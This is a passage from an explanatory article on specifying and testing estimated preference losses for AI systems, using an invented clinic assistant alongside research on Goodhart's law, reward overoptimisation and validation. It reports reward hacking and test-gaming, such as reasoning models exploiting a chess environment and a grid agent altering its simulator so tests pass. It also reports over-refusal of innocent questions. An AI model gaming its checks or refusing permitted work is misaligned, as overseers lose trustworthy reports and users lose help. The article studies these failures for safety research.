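| lowest estimate only | no limit | 0.100 | 1 | 1.000 |

The estimated loss falls all the way down the table, while the true loss falls slightly and then rises a lot. The clinic cannot see the last column, but it can calculate the upper bound once it has measured the mean error on randomly drawn behaviours. The bound is lowest at *q* = 0.7, which here is close to the fraction with the lowest true loss.

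Designers can get a tighter bound for strong selection by measuring the mean squared error. Hanneke and colleagues note that theories of best-of-N sampling often use this measure. Selection multiplies the mean squared error by at most *C*, so its square root grows by a factor of at most √*C*. For the plane, the square root is 0.171, which gives a bound of about 0.73 at *q* = 0.1, where the simpler method gave no useful bound.

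Best-of-N sampling has a similar limit. A system can only pick a behaviour that it has drawn, and in *N* independent draws it draws each behaviour *N* × *p*(*b*) times on average. Picking one of the draws can therefore make a behaviour at most *N* times as likely, so *C* is at most *N*.

### What the limit costs

The lowest mean loss the clinic can get from limited optimisation is 0.452. It could have done better by choosing (1, 0), which patients had already rated at 0.40. The method does badly here because it starts from shares drawn at random, most of which aren't very good. If the clinic started from the conduct of experienced receptionists, it would probably begin with a lower loss. But it would then need to measure the mean error over their conduct, and the assistant could never do anything that no receptionist does.

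The limit that keeps disasters rare also keeps unusually good behaviour rare. If one plan in a million under the sampling distribution is a brilliant way to shorten waiting times, a system with *C* = 10 will choose it with probability at most 1 in 100,000. Designers who want an AI system to find solutions that people would never think of therefore need a large *C*.

The limit also has to apply to the whole sequence of decisions. Suppose an assistant makes 20 decisions in a row and each time picks at random from the best-scored half of its options. Each decision has *C* = 2, but a particular sequence of 20 can become 2²⁰ (more than a million) times as likely. A guarantee that holds on average over complete sequences would then be worthless.

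RLHF uses a softer limit. Its usual penalty depends on the average logarithm of the ratio π(*b*)/*p*(*b*) over the trained system's behaviour, so it doesn't cap the ratio for any one behaviour. Raising the probability of a disastrous response from one in a million to 5%, and scaling down all other probabilities to make room, adds about 0.49 nats to this average. That is less than the 0.69 nats added by choosing at random from the best-scored half, although it makes the disaster 50,000 times as likely. The penalty still discourages large changes overall, but designers cannot use it to get the *C*-fold bound.

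### When more optimisation starts to do harm

*Goodhart's law* is the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises mathematical work that distinguishes several versions of the law by how often very large errors occur, where the error is the proxy's score minus the true value. When extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, selecting for higher scores remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between score and value among the top-scoring systems falls to zero, and selecting harder brings no benefit. In the worst case, the correlation turns negative and further optimisation lowers the true value, possibly without limit.

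The benefit can disappear suddenly, as in this invented example. Suppose the true values of behaviours follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores nearly every behaviour correctly, but overrates one in a thousand, chosen at random, by 10 points. The half with the highest scores has a mean true value of about 0.8, and the top hundredth about 2.4. The top thousandth consists almost entirely of overrated behaviours, so its mean true value is about 0. It would be below 0 if the overrated behaviours were unusually bad, as at (1, 1).

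Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Designers cannot write down people's true goals, so they cannot measure how common extreme errors are, and errors can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy doesn't constrain. Maier and colleagues therefore recommend limiting optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting what a model can represent. But their mathematical results, as they acknowledge, cover only particular families of distributions. Also, not knowing how common extreme errors are doesn't show that they are common. The more modest claim that designers can't locate the turning point in advance holds for the clinic too. The plane's values improve steadily from a random choice to full optimisation.

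Experiments can compare the proxy with a better measure during optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did this for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Cross and colleagues report that Gao's team found regular laws for the resulting losses in GPT-3 language models. In another case, Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots on immediate ratings, and satisfaction rose while utility fell.

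Other evidence comes from systems that exploited a flaw in their task. Maier and colleagues recall an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. They also cite a 2025 study in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a chess program. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. These cases show that optimisation, including by recent language models, can find unintended flaws in a task, but not how true value changes as optimisation increases, which the clinic would need to know to set *q*.

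### Objectives that score outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, which gave the lower bound on how many bits a safe reward function needs, also considers what a system can achieve with fewer. Marklund and colleagues compare a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, which falls over and is useless but harmless, with a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward function and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. In their model, acting without information is therefore worth much more than competently pursuing an unrelated goal, and they place the threshold for catastrophe between the two values.

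One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that writes software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Both changes increase the reward, and together they create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could forbid these two changes after discovering them, but the paper argues that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

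The paper's positive result, *Goldilocks' law*, applies to a system penalised for moving away from an uninformed starting policy. For any positive amount of information about people's preferences, the system can do better than it would without information, using some reward function that contains no more than that amount and some level of optimisation pressure. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The railway table shows the same pattern, with human value rising to 0.81 before it collapses.

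Goldilocks' law, like the fragility theorems, is only an existence result. It supports limiting optimisation, but it doesn't show that a developer's existing reward function has a helpful level of optimisation pressure, how to find that level, or how large the improvement would be.

The paper is about *consequentialist* objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the system produced them, and contrasts them with objectives that evaluate actions directly. A preference loss for conduct is the second kind, so the theorem about bits doesn't directly apply to the clinic. A loss for conduct could also penalise tampering with the simulator even if no blackout followed. That helps only if the estimated loss for tampering is accurate, and the plane's estimate for conduct was off by 0.9. Scoring conduct also gives up some of the appeal of outcome-based objectives. As Marklund and colleagues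 point out, a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, whereas people who judge conduct have to be able to tell a good method from a bad one.

Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce, which is more than their theorems establish. The bound on bits assumes that rewards are independent between outcomes, or at least between known groups of outcomes, and that the system fully maximises its objective. But developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system doesn't explicitly maximise an objective, and they leave to future work the conditions under which it is safe.

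### What counts as a catastrophe

In the fragility theorems, a catastrophe is the lowest value in the model, even if that value is only disappointing. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) want a definition that separates a broken vase from the loss of what people have built. They reject the best possible performance as the point of comparison, because a system can fall short of it and still do a lot of good. They also reject the worst possible performance, because it represents an AI that deliberately seeks what people hate, while most concern is about an AI that causes harm while pursuing something else.

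They use two other reference points instead. The *baseline value* is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to people's preferences. More precisely, it uses the probability distribution over courses of events that has the shortest computer program. Performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value),

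where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0.5, the agent has wiped out at least half of the difference. Here a larger η means a worse catastrophe, whereas Cross and colleagues use the same letter for a level of value, so that a smaller η is worse.

In the paper's small example, the world moves around a grid of 48 by 48 squares, and people gradually steer it towards a square they like. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. In a larger example, a Minecraft player has spent a long time building a city. A very short program could fill every cell of the game's world with a random type of block, which would destroy the city. That result would still be better than the worst case, in which the player has a phobia of spiders and every building looks like a giant spider.

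The baseline is a useful addition to the clinic's pass mark. If patients would give the receptionists' present conduct a mean loss of 0.42, an assistant with a mean loss of 0.452 would pass at 0.5 but still be worse than no assistant. The orthogonal value is harder to apply. It would describe a world that reflected nothing patients want, perhaps one without appointments, records or a clinic. Even the assistant at (1, 1), which has the worst possible rating, might do far less damage than that.

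The definition can also miss rare disasters, because it measures the average performance of a process for designing agents, before anyone knows which agent the process will produce. Suppose a process in the grid example yields an agent worth 9 nine times out of ten, and an agent worth 0 once in ten. Its average is 8.1, above the baseline of 7.8, so the definition doesn't count it as catastrophic to any degree, although one agent in ten destroys everything people had gained. Designers who want to guard against that agent would need a separate limit on its probability.

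## Testing the estimate and the system before relying on them

The plane matched every rating, but minimising it produced the worst assistant in the square. The clinic could have discovered this before building anything. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so that designers can correct an estimate that fails an early test before running the later ones.

### Predicting ratings held out at random

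Designers set some ratings aside, fit the function to the rest, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside. With few ratings, they can hold out each one in turn, which is a form of *cross-validation*. If the clinic holds out any one of its six ratings, the other five determine the same plane, which predicts the held-out rating exactly. All six errors would therefore be zero, even though the function is wrong by 0.9 at (1, 1).

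A pass therefore shows only that the function can predict behaviours like those already rated. A failure is more informative, because it means that the function has the wrong form or has fitted the noise in the other ratings. If the means come from 16 raters and have a standard error of 0.05, prediction errors of about 0.05 are as good as anyone could expect, and much larger errors count as a failure.

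Designers who use held-out ratings to choose between several functions need a further set to measure the chosen function's error, because it may have scored best on the first set by luck. The questions should also be new. *RewardBench 2* tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the older RewardBench. Part of that drop must come from the format, since guessing is right 25% of the time with four answers and 50% with two. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", so designers should also measure the error separately for each kind of behaviour.

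### Predicting ratings in a region left out of the fit

People who make environmental maps from scattered measurements have argued for years about how to hold out data for testing. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) reviews the dispute. In one study it cites, a model of forest biomass in central Africa explained 53% or 14% of the variation, depending on how the researchers tested it. When measurements are clustered, a point held out at random usually has a close neighbour among the points used to fit the model, which makes the test too easy. Holding out whole regions can make the test too hard if the measurements already cover the map well. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend splitting the data so that the test points are about as far from the fitted points as the places where people will use the map.

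The clinic can match the distances by holding out (0.5, 0.5). This is the nearest rated behaviour to (1, 1), and it is 0.5 away both from (1, 1) and from its own nearest neighbours, measured by the larger difference in either share. The plane fitted to the remaining ratings still predicts its rating of 0.40 exactly. Matching distances is not enough, however, if the loss follows a different pattern in the new region, a difficulty that Linnenbrink and colleagues also acknowledge for maps.

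To test the fit in the corner, the quarter of the square where both shares exceed one half, the clinic needs patients' ratings of behaviours from that quarter. Suppose it draws these behaviours at random and keeps the ratings out of the fit. The plane's mean error there would be 0.28, compared with 0.03 over the rest of the square. The larger error would show that the fit does not extend to behaviours that combine the two habits.

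With written scenarios, the left-out region can be descriptions that use familiar words but mean something different. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies. They compared ratings from 374 people with those of four language models, including Centaur, which was fine-tuned on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. For example, on a scale from −4 to 4, people gave 2.60 to campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

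The high correlations were also less impressive than they look, because every original scenario was clearly good or clearly bad. A program that gave one score to all the good scenarios and another to all the bad ones would also have reached 0.99. The four models are old or small by 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. But any estimate that works from text can be tested this way, by changing "asks before moving the appointment" to "asks after moving the appointment" and checking whether the prediction changes as much as patients' ratings do.

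### Rating the behaviours that the estimate scores best

An optimiser selects behaviours with low estimated loss whether or not the estimates are correct, so designers should find the behaviours with the lowest estimates and ask people to rate them. For the plane, one question about (1, 1) is enough to reveal the error.

After correcting the function, the designers have to search again. The earlier function with *a*²*d*² in place of *ad*, which fits all seven ratings, is lowest at *a* = 1 and *d* = 1/3 (or the reverse). It gives 0.33 there, while the true loss is 0.40, so the error at the best-scored behaviour has fallen from 0.9 to 0.07. With 16 raters, the clinic could hardly distinguish an error of 0.07 from chance. It would need about 64 to be fairly confident that the error is real.

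A reward model for text has far more behaviours to search. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) made a complete search possible by limiting answers to a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model treats as one unit. Ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 each, as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among words for murder and rape. The paper found that reward models systematically undervalued references to several identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful content. Models trained for similar purposes also differed widely, so finding no problem in one does not show that another is free of problems.

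Nobody can score every possible longer answer, so researchers must search selectively. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method for finding answers that a reward model scores highly but human or AI judges consider poor. The method found such answers for three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, and another to answers without punctuation. These tricks carried over weakly or not at all between the reward models tested. Designers could therefore use a second estimate to flag suspicious answers, unless both estimates make the same mistake. The clinic's longer formula, with squares and a product, would not help because it gives the same plane.

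If a search finds nothing, it may only have been too weak, and a system in training may search harder than the designers did.

### Testing again after the system has been trained

Tests of the estimate alone do not reliably predict what training with it will produce. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares two reward models, with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, that performed similarly on a benchmark of 3,162 questions about human preferences. The larger one had a clear advantage when the researchers used them for training. *RewardBench 2* reports that results can get much worse if the reward model and the system in training come from different model families, so choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score isn't enough.

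Designers therefore have to collect new ratings of what the trained system does. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports a failure that shows why these ratings should come from a source other than the training estimate. Systems trained with a strong emphasis on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another reward model, which had played no part in training, penalised them. The problem did not appear on a second dataset, where the requests were harmful and refusal was correct, so a test made up only of dangerous requests would have missed it.

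Checking the estimate against a second reward model first takes little effort, but that model is also only an estimate. The clinic should draw random cases from the new assistant's log and ask patients to rate them. If the estimated loss has fallen since training but the patients' ratings have got worse, the assistant has probably exploited an error in the estimate. If engineers change the assistant in response, they will need new cases and ratings, because they used the old ones to choose the new version.

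### Many requirements instead of one loss

All four tests treat the loss as a single function. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace it with a large population of requirements, each with its own loss, cases and pass mark. They call this *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of how well success on a sample carries over to new cases. Developers train a system on some requirements drawn at random from the population and test it on others. The aim is a system with only a small probability of failing a randomly drawn requirement.

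As with the self-driving car, the pass marks prevent good routine conduct from making up for a rare failure. Suppose engineers retrain the clinic's assistant, and its mean loss in ordinary cases falls from 0.45 to 0.44, but it now cancels two urgent treatments per thousand cases instead of one. If cancellations still have a mean rating of 0.90, its overall mean loss falls from 0.450 to 0.441, so it seems to have improved. The clinic could instead set one requirement for ordinary cases, with a pass mark of 0.5, and another for patients whose treatment cannot wait. The assistant already met the first requirement before retraining, so doing better on it cannot offset worse results on the second.

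This protection applies within each requirement, but not across the whole population. A system with a 5% probability of failing a randomly drawn requirement might fail exactly the ones about urgent treatment. Designers who find that unacceptable have to make those requirements compulsory, or at least give them a large share of the population.

### What the validation theorem guarantees

The main test measures how much worse a system does on new requirements than on those used in training. For each requirement, take the amount by which the mean loss exceeds the pass mark, or zero if it does not, and square it. The *misalignment gap* is the average of these squares over the whole population minus their average over the training requirements. To estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to draw

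N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements and k = 1/ε cases for each,

both rounded up. The testers also make *N* random draws from the training requirements, with repetition, and take *k* new cases for each draw. They then subtract one average from the other. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 cases over both samples.

Each average has two sources of error. The first is chance variation in which requirements are drawn, which is at most 0.025 with 3,506 draws. The second is a bias from using only *k* = 10 cases per requirement. A system exactly at the pass mark will sometimes appear to exceed it by chance, and these errors do not cancel because results below the mark count as zero, not as negative amounts. This bias is at most 1/(4*k*), or 0.025. Each average is therefore within 0.05 of its true value, and the difference between the two averages is within 0.1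 of its true value.

An accuracy of ε = 0.1 is not very useful here, because the excesses are squared. A system that met every training requirement but missed every other pass mark by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, which the test could not distinguish from zero. An accuracy of 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million cases. The paper has a second method whose total number of cases grows more slowly as ε shrinks. But with the constants in its proof, that method would need about four million cases at ε = 0.1, so it needs fewer cases than the first method only at much greater accuracy. A small gap is not by itself evidence of good conduct, since a system that fails training and fresh requirements equally badly has a gap of zero.

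A simpler test in the same paper would suit a clinic better. Testers draw 2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, take ln 2/(2γ²) cases for each, and accept the system only if it passes every requirement. If the system missed more than a share ε of all requirements by more than a margin γ, it would pass the test with probability at most δ. With ε and γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the test takes 60 requirements with 35 cases each, or 2,100 cases. A system with a true loss exactly at every pass mark would fail about half of the requirements by chance and almost never pass the test, so even a good system needs true losses somewhat below the marks. If ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, a system with a true loss 0.1 below every mark would pass about 91% of the time.

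These guarantees assume that the developers fixed the system before the test, that the losses lie between 0 and 1, and that the testers drew requirements and cases independently from fixed populations. They also take each requirement's loss as given. If the clinic used the plane as the loss for all 60 requirements, an assistant at (1, 1) would have an estimated loss of 0.1 in every case and pass easily.

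Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a population of requirements that represents what people want. A thousand near-copies of one requirement add little, and each kind's share of the population determines how much it matters. They suggest that an AI system could write requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the system under test. They also have no general theory of when success on a limited number of training requirements extends to new ones. Their training method guarantees success only on the training requirements, and only under strong assumptions. For 100 requirements and a slack of 0.1, the proof requires about 24,000 rounds of training, each producing a separate model.

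### Relying on a person to recognise a bad outcome

An earlier approach used human observers instead of written requirements. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) considered a system trained in a simulator. Their *human validator assumption* is that a person who watches a simulated sequence of events can tell whether it is aligned with human interests. If people watch ln(1/ν)/δ randomly drawn sequences and approve all of them, then with confidence 1 − ν at most a share δ of the system's sequences are bad. Showing that the share is at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 300 sequences, as in the calculation for disasters in the clinic's log.

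In one of the paper's examples, a fleet of self-driving cars is rewarded for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping to the speed limit. The cars stop, wait for their confused passengers to get out, lock the doors, and drive off empty at exactly the speed limit. Anyone watching would see something had gone wrong. In another example, a chatbot rewarded for making people happy finds that less intelligent people are happier, and gradually makes its users less intelligent. The simulator doesn't record intelligence, so an observer would see only contented users and approve.

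The guarantee therefore depends on the observer's ability to recognise harm, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect observers to manage this only in narrow applications. The guarantee also covers only the simulator, because they set aside harms that arise later in the real world, such as unrest among drivers who lose their jobs, as side effects that any technology can have. For the clinic, a reviewer could spot a cancelled chemotherapy session in a simulated week, but would probably miss a patient who stops telling her doctor things because too many people can read her file.

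### Looking for a short set of test questions

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a test, like a driving test, that could show whether any robot shared a person's values from its answers to a few questions. In their strictest definition, a robot is aligned if its behaviour is optimal under the person's reward function.

Under two assumptions, a short test can prove that a robot will not behave badly. The robot must always choose what is best under some reward function of its own, and that function must be a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. Each of the robot's preferences then rules out some combinations of weights, and a few well-chosen questions can rule out every combination that would lead to bad conduct. In one example, a robot crosses an island of white squares to reach a green goal without entering the blue water. Two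 questions are enough, one to check that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more white squares, and one to check that it prefers white squares to water.

Brown and colleagues prove that, without these assumptions, testers who can only watch the robot's actions cannot establish exact alignment from any finite number of observations. For example, a robot that makes a mistake in a given situation 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of getting it right 100 times in a row.

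When a person cannot write down her reward function, the method first learns it from her choices. In a driving simulation with an artificial person, one test was perfectly accurate with only six of the 100 comparisons collected. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

Errors in an estimate also carry over to any test built from it. The plane falls as either share rises, so the clinic could ask whether an assistant prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 0). An assistant that minimises the plane and one that minimises the patients' true loss would both pass, but the first would then choose (1, 1), while the second would keep one of the shares low. The answers no longer determine what the assistant will do, because the true loss is not a weighted sum of the two shares.

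### Which results justify which use

How much testing an estimate needs depends on what it is for. The plane is off by no more than about 0.03 for behaviours with *a* + *d* of at most 1, so the clinic could use it there for some purposes. A good result for a target holds only for the amount of optimisation the designers tested, so if they later train the system harder, they have to repeat the last two tests.

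| Use of the estimate | Results that would justify it | The clinic's plane |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a finished assistant | On fresh ratings of that assistant's own cases, the error in the mean is smaller than the distance between its estimated loss and the pass mark. Rare hazards have a separate requirement. | Usable if *a* + *d* is at most 1 and the estimate is more than 0.03 from the pass mark |
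| Filter among candidates | Patients rank a sample of the candidates as the estimate does, including those it scores best. | Usable for the supplier's three assistants, but not if (1, 1) is among the candidates |
| Target for training | Repeated searches find no large error among the best-scored behaviours. After training, patients' ratings of new cases agree with the estimate, and the system meets separate requirements for rare hazards. | Not usable, because its best-scored behaviour has an estimate of 0.1 and a rating of 1.0 |

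## Whether such an estimate can specify human values

Suppose the clinic removed all error from its questionnaire. Every patient rates every pair (*a*, *d*), nobody misreads a description or clicks hastily, and everyone agrees to average the ratings. The estimated loss then matches the patients' answers across the whole square, from 0.375 for the best assistant to 1.0 for the worst. The designers would still have to show that these answers reflect what patients value, and that they help with behaviours the two shares cannot describe.

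Researchers often take the first of these steps without arguing for it. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences instead. They chose the papers from those citing four well-known works, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from comparisons, so their sample probably over-represents researchers who work with preferences.

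### The same answers from opposite preferences

A person's behaviour depends on what she wants and on how she turns her wants into actions, and nobody can observe either directly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent her wants by a reward function *R*. They represent the second part by a *planner* *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy π, meaning an action for every situation. An observer who knows her policy completely still knows only that

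*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that returns π whatever the reward is. Even complete knowledge of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Questionnaire answers are a form of behaviour, so they rule out none either.

The Bradley-Terry model gives a simple example. In that model, the probability that a patient chooses *b* over *b′* depends only on k(L(*b′*) − L(*b*)). If we replace every loss L by 1 − L and replace k by −k, nothing changes:

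(−k) × [(1 − L(*b′*)) − (1 − L(*b*))] = k(L(*b′*) − L(*b*)).

The patients may usually pick what they prefer, or they may have the opposite preferences and usually pick what they dislike. Their choices fit both explanations equally well. Designers sensibly rule out the second by assuming that k is positive, but no choice could confirm that assumption.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where choosing between two theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. In the clinic the choice makes a large difference, because engineers who minimise L build an assistant with a loss of 0.375, while engineers who minimise 1 − L build the one at (1, 1).

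A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program. Any explanation of a person's behaviour contains enough information to produce her policy, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

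- She wants nothing and simply follows π.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation also adds very little to its length. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present this last claim as a conjecture, and their results assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

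The best reply is that people interpret one another every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they could not have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Designers can build in a few such assumptions and infer the rest from data.

That rules out the absurd explanations, but harder choices remain. Patients gave 0.70 to the assistant that asks about everything. They may care little about controlling their appointments, or they may care a lot but have answered out of momentary irritation. The designers have to decide whether the irritation is part of the loss or an error in reporting it. Asking patients may not settle this, because people's opinions about their own rationality can shift. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study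 in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a decision puzzle, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers.

### Questions that create the preference

The clinic's measurement model, yᵢ = L(bᵢ) + eᵢ, assumes that patients have a loss in mind before anyone asks. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in psychology and economics that casts doubt on this. People contradict themselves when they switch between ratings and choices, and after choosing an option they often value it more and the rejected one less. If a patient forms her preference while answering the questionnaire, she had no earlier preference for her answer to misreport.

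Suppose patients have never thought about a particular assistant. Their mean loss is 0.40 when they are asked how much they would like it, and 0.60 when they are asked how bad it would be. If the limit is 0.5, the assistant passes at a clinic that uses the first wording three quarters of the time, where the average is 0.45, but fails at one that uses the second wording three quarters of the time, where the average is 0.55. On this view the patients have no true loss for the assistant, so neither clinic could get closer to one by collecting more answers.

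However, the evidence applies more to some questions than to others. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. The repeated kidney questions fit this, since people rarely changed their answers to the easy pairs. The clinic could vary the wording and order of its questions, rely on the ratings that stay the same, and treat the loss as unsettled where the ratings change.

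It could also help patients form a considered preference, for instance by showing them a month of an assistant's decisions and letting them discuss them together. Whoever runs the discussion chooses the information and examples, which gives them influence they should disclose. This still seems better than letting the result depend on how a question happens to be worded.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

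A numerical loss makes any two behaviours comparable, but many philosophers doubt that all values can be compared in this way. For example, a patient may be unable to say whether she prefers assistant A, which guards her privacy, or assistant B, which gets her seen sooner. If the two were equal for her, a slightly better version of A, such as one that also sends a reminder on the day of her appointment, would have to be better than B. If she still can't choose, then A and B were not equal for her and neither was better, so no pair of numbers describes her view.

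A defender of the single number can answer that the patient has an exact preference but can't detect it. After a small improvement to A, the difference would then still be too small for her to notice. It is hard to tell from ratings which account is right, since both predict hesitation and inconsistent answers.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend representations that allow for incomparable values, such as a range instead of a single number. If A has a loss between 0.3 and 0.6 and B has one between 0.4 and 0.5, the ranges overlap, and the designers can leave the pair unranked.

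Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences omit people's reasons. Suppose two patients both give 0.40 to an assistant that passes on all their details. One trusts doctors, and the other thinks strangers already have his file. If newspapers report that doctors have been reading celebrities' records, the first patient may change her mind, but the second probably won't. The designers could not have predicted this difference from the identical ratings. People often express such reasons in words like "intrusive" or "considerate", which both describe and evaluate conduct. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to learn what these concepts mean, so that the systems can model how people arrive at a preference.

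In practice, the clinic must still choose when two patients want the only free slot on Friday, even if their claims are incomparable. Eckersley's partial orders left the same difficulty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values against each other, and booking a check-up is probably such a task. The clinic can reduce the number of trade-offs by setting separate requirements for privacy and waiting times. But if no assistant can meet both requirements, the clinic has to lower one of them, which again means comparing the two values.

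### Situations that existing concepts do not cover

Patients could rate every assistant in the square because they already knew what it means to ask someone or to pass on her details. Now suppose a new kind of program, unlike anything the raters have encountered, can study a patient's messages and records and answer questions as she would. The clinic's assistant asks this stand-in its booking questions instead of contacting her. Other clinics can question the stand-in too, but they never receive her file.

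The designers can try to place this behaviour in the square, but to do so they have to decide whether consulting the stand-in counts as asking the patient, and whether sharing the stand-in counts as passing on her details. The losses come from the patients' complete and accurate ratings.

| | Sharing it passes on nothing (*d* = 0) | Sharing it passes on everything (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting it counts as asking (*a* = 0) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
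| Consulting it does not count (*a* = 1) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Perhaps none of the four is right. Patients gave 0.70 to the assistant at (0, 0) because they disliked the interruptions, and the stand-in doesn't interrupt them.

More ratings of familiar assistants wouldn't help, because they measure only the combined effect of several things that have occurred together until now. When the assistant asked a patient, it also interrupted her, she knew about the decision and made it herself, and she usually got the time she wanted. With the stand-in, these things no longer all occur together.

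*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *model splintering* for this kind of change, in which the features and concepts that a system relies on shift as the world changes. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the harmless example of deciding whether a picture of a new combination of sausage and bread shows a hot dog.

The clinic could ask patients about the stand-in, which works if they have a view that nobody had collected. If they have none, the situation is *morally underdefined*, meaning that people's present concepts and commitments support several answers. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes cases where there is an answer to what a person ought to do but she can't find it from cases where the answer is indeterminate. More information can resolve her uncertainty in the first kind of case. In the second,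 a patient who writes 0.30 is partly deciding what "asking" will mean from now on.

The United States faced a legal question of this kind before the Civil War. The Constitution seemed to rule out secession, but nobody had settled whether the president could act to prevent it. President Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government could not stop it. His successor, Abraham Lincoln, claimed war powers to stop it. Precedent was consistent with both positions, and reading earlier cases more closely would not have removed the need to choose between them.

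Some inventions don't create this problem. Patients who had never used video appointments could soon judge them by convenience and quality of care. The argument matters most for systems powerful enough to change many things at once, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. For example, suppose engineers could make imperfect digital copies of people's brains. The copies might save people from death but alter their personalities or erase some of their memories. Ratings of ordinary medical treatments give little guidance on how much alteration would be acceptable, and people might not be able to undo a mistake.

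### Preferences that change with the system

Patients' preferences may change over the next year, and the assistant may be one of the causes. Kanwal and Tran cite evidence that values differ between generations, that people care about different things as they age, and that hunger or scarcity can change what they want within hours. Technology also changes preferences. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which researchers added simple artificial agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs, and cooperation increased across the whole network.

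If a system influences the people who rate it, it can lower its loss by behaving better or by changing what they think of its behaviour. For example, the clinic might install the assistant at (1, 1), which patients rated at 1.0, ask them again a year later, and find that their mean rating is now 0.45, so the assistant passes at 0.5. The rating would be the same whether the patients had learned that their fears were groundless or had given up expecting any privacy.

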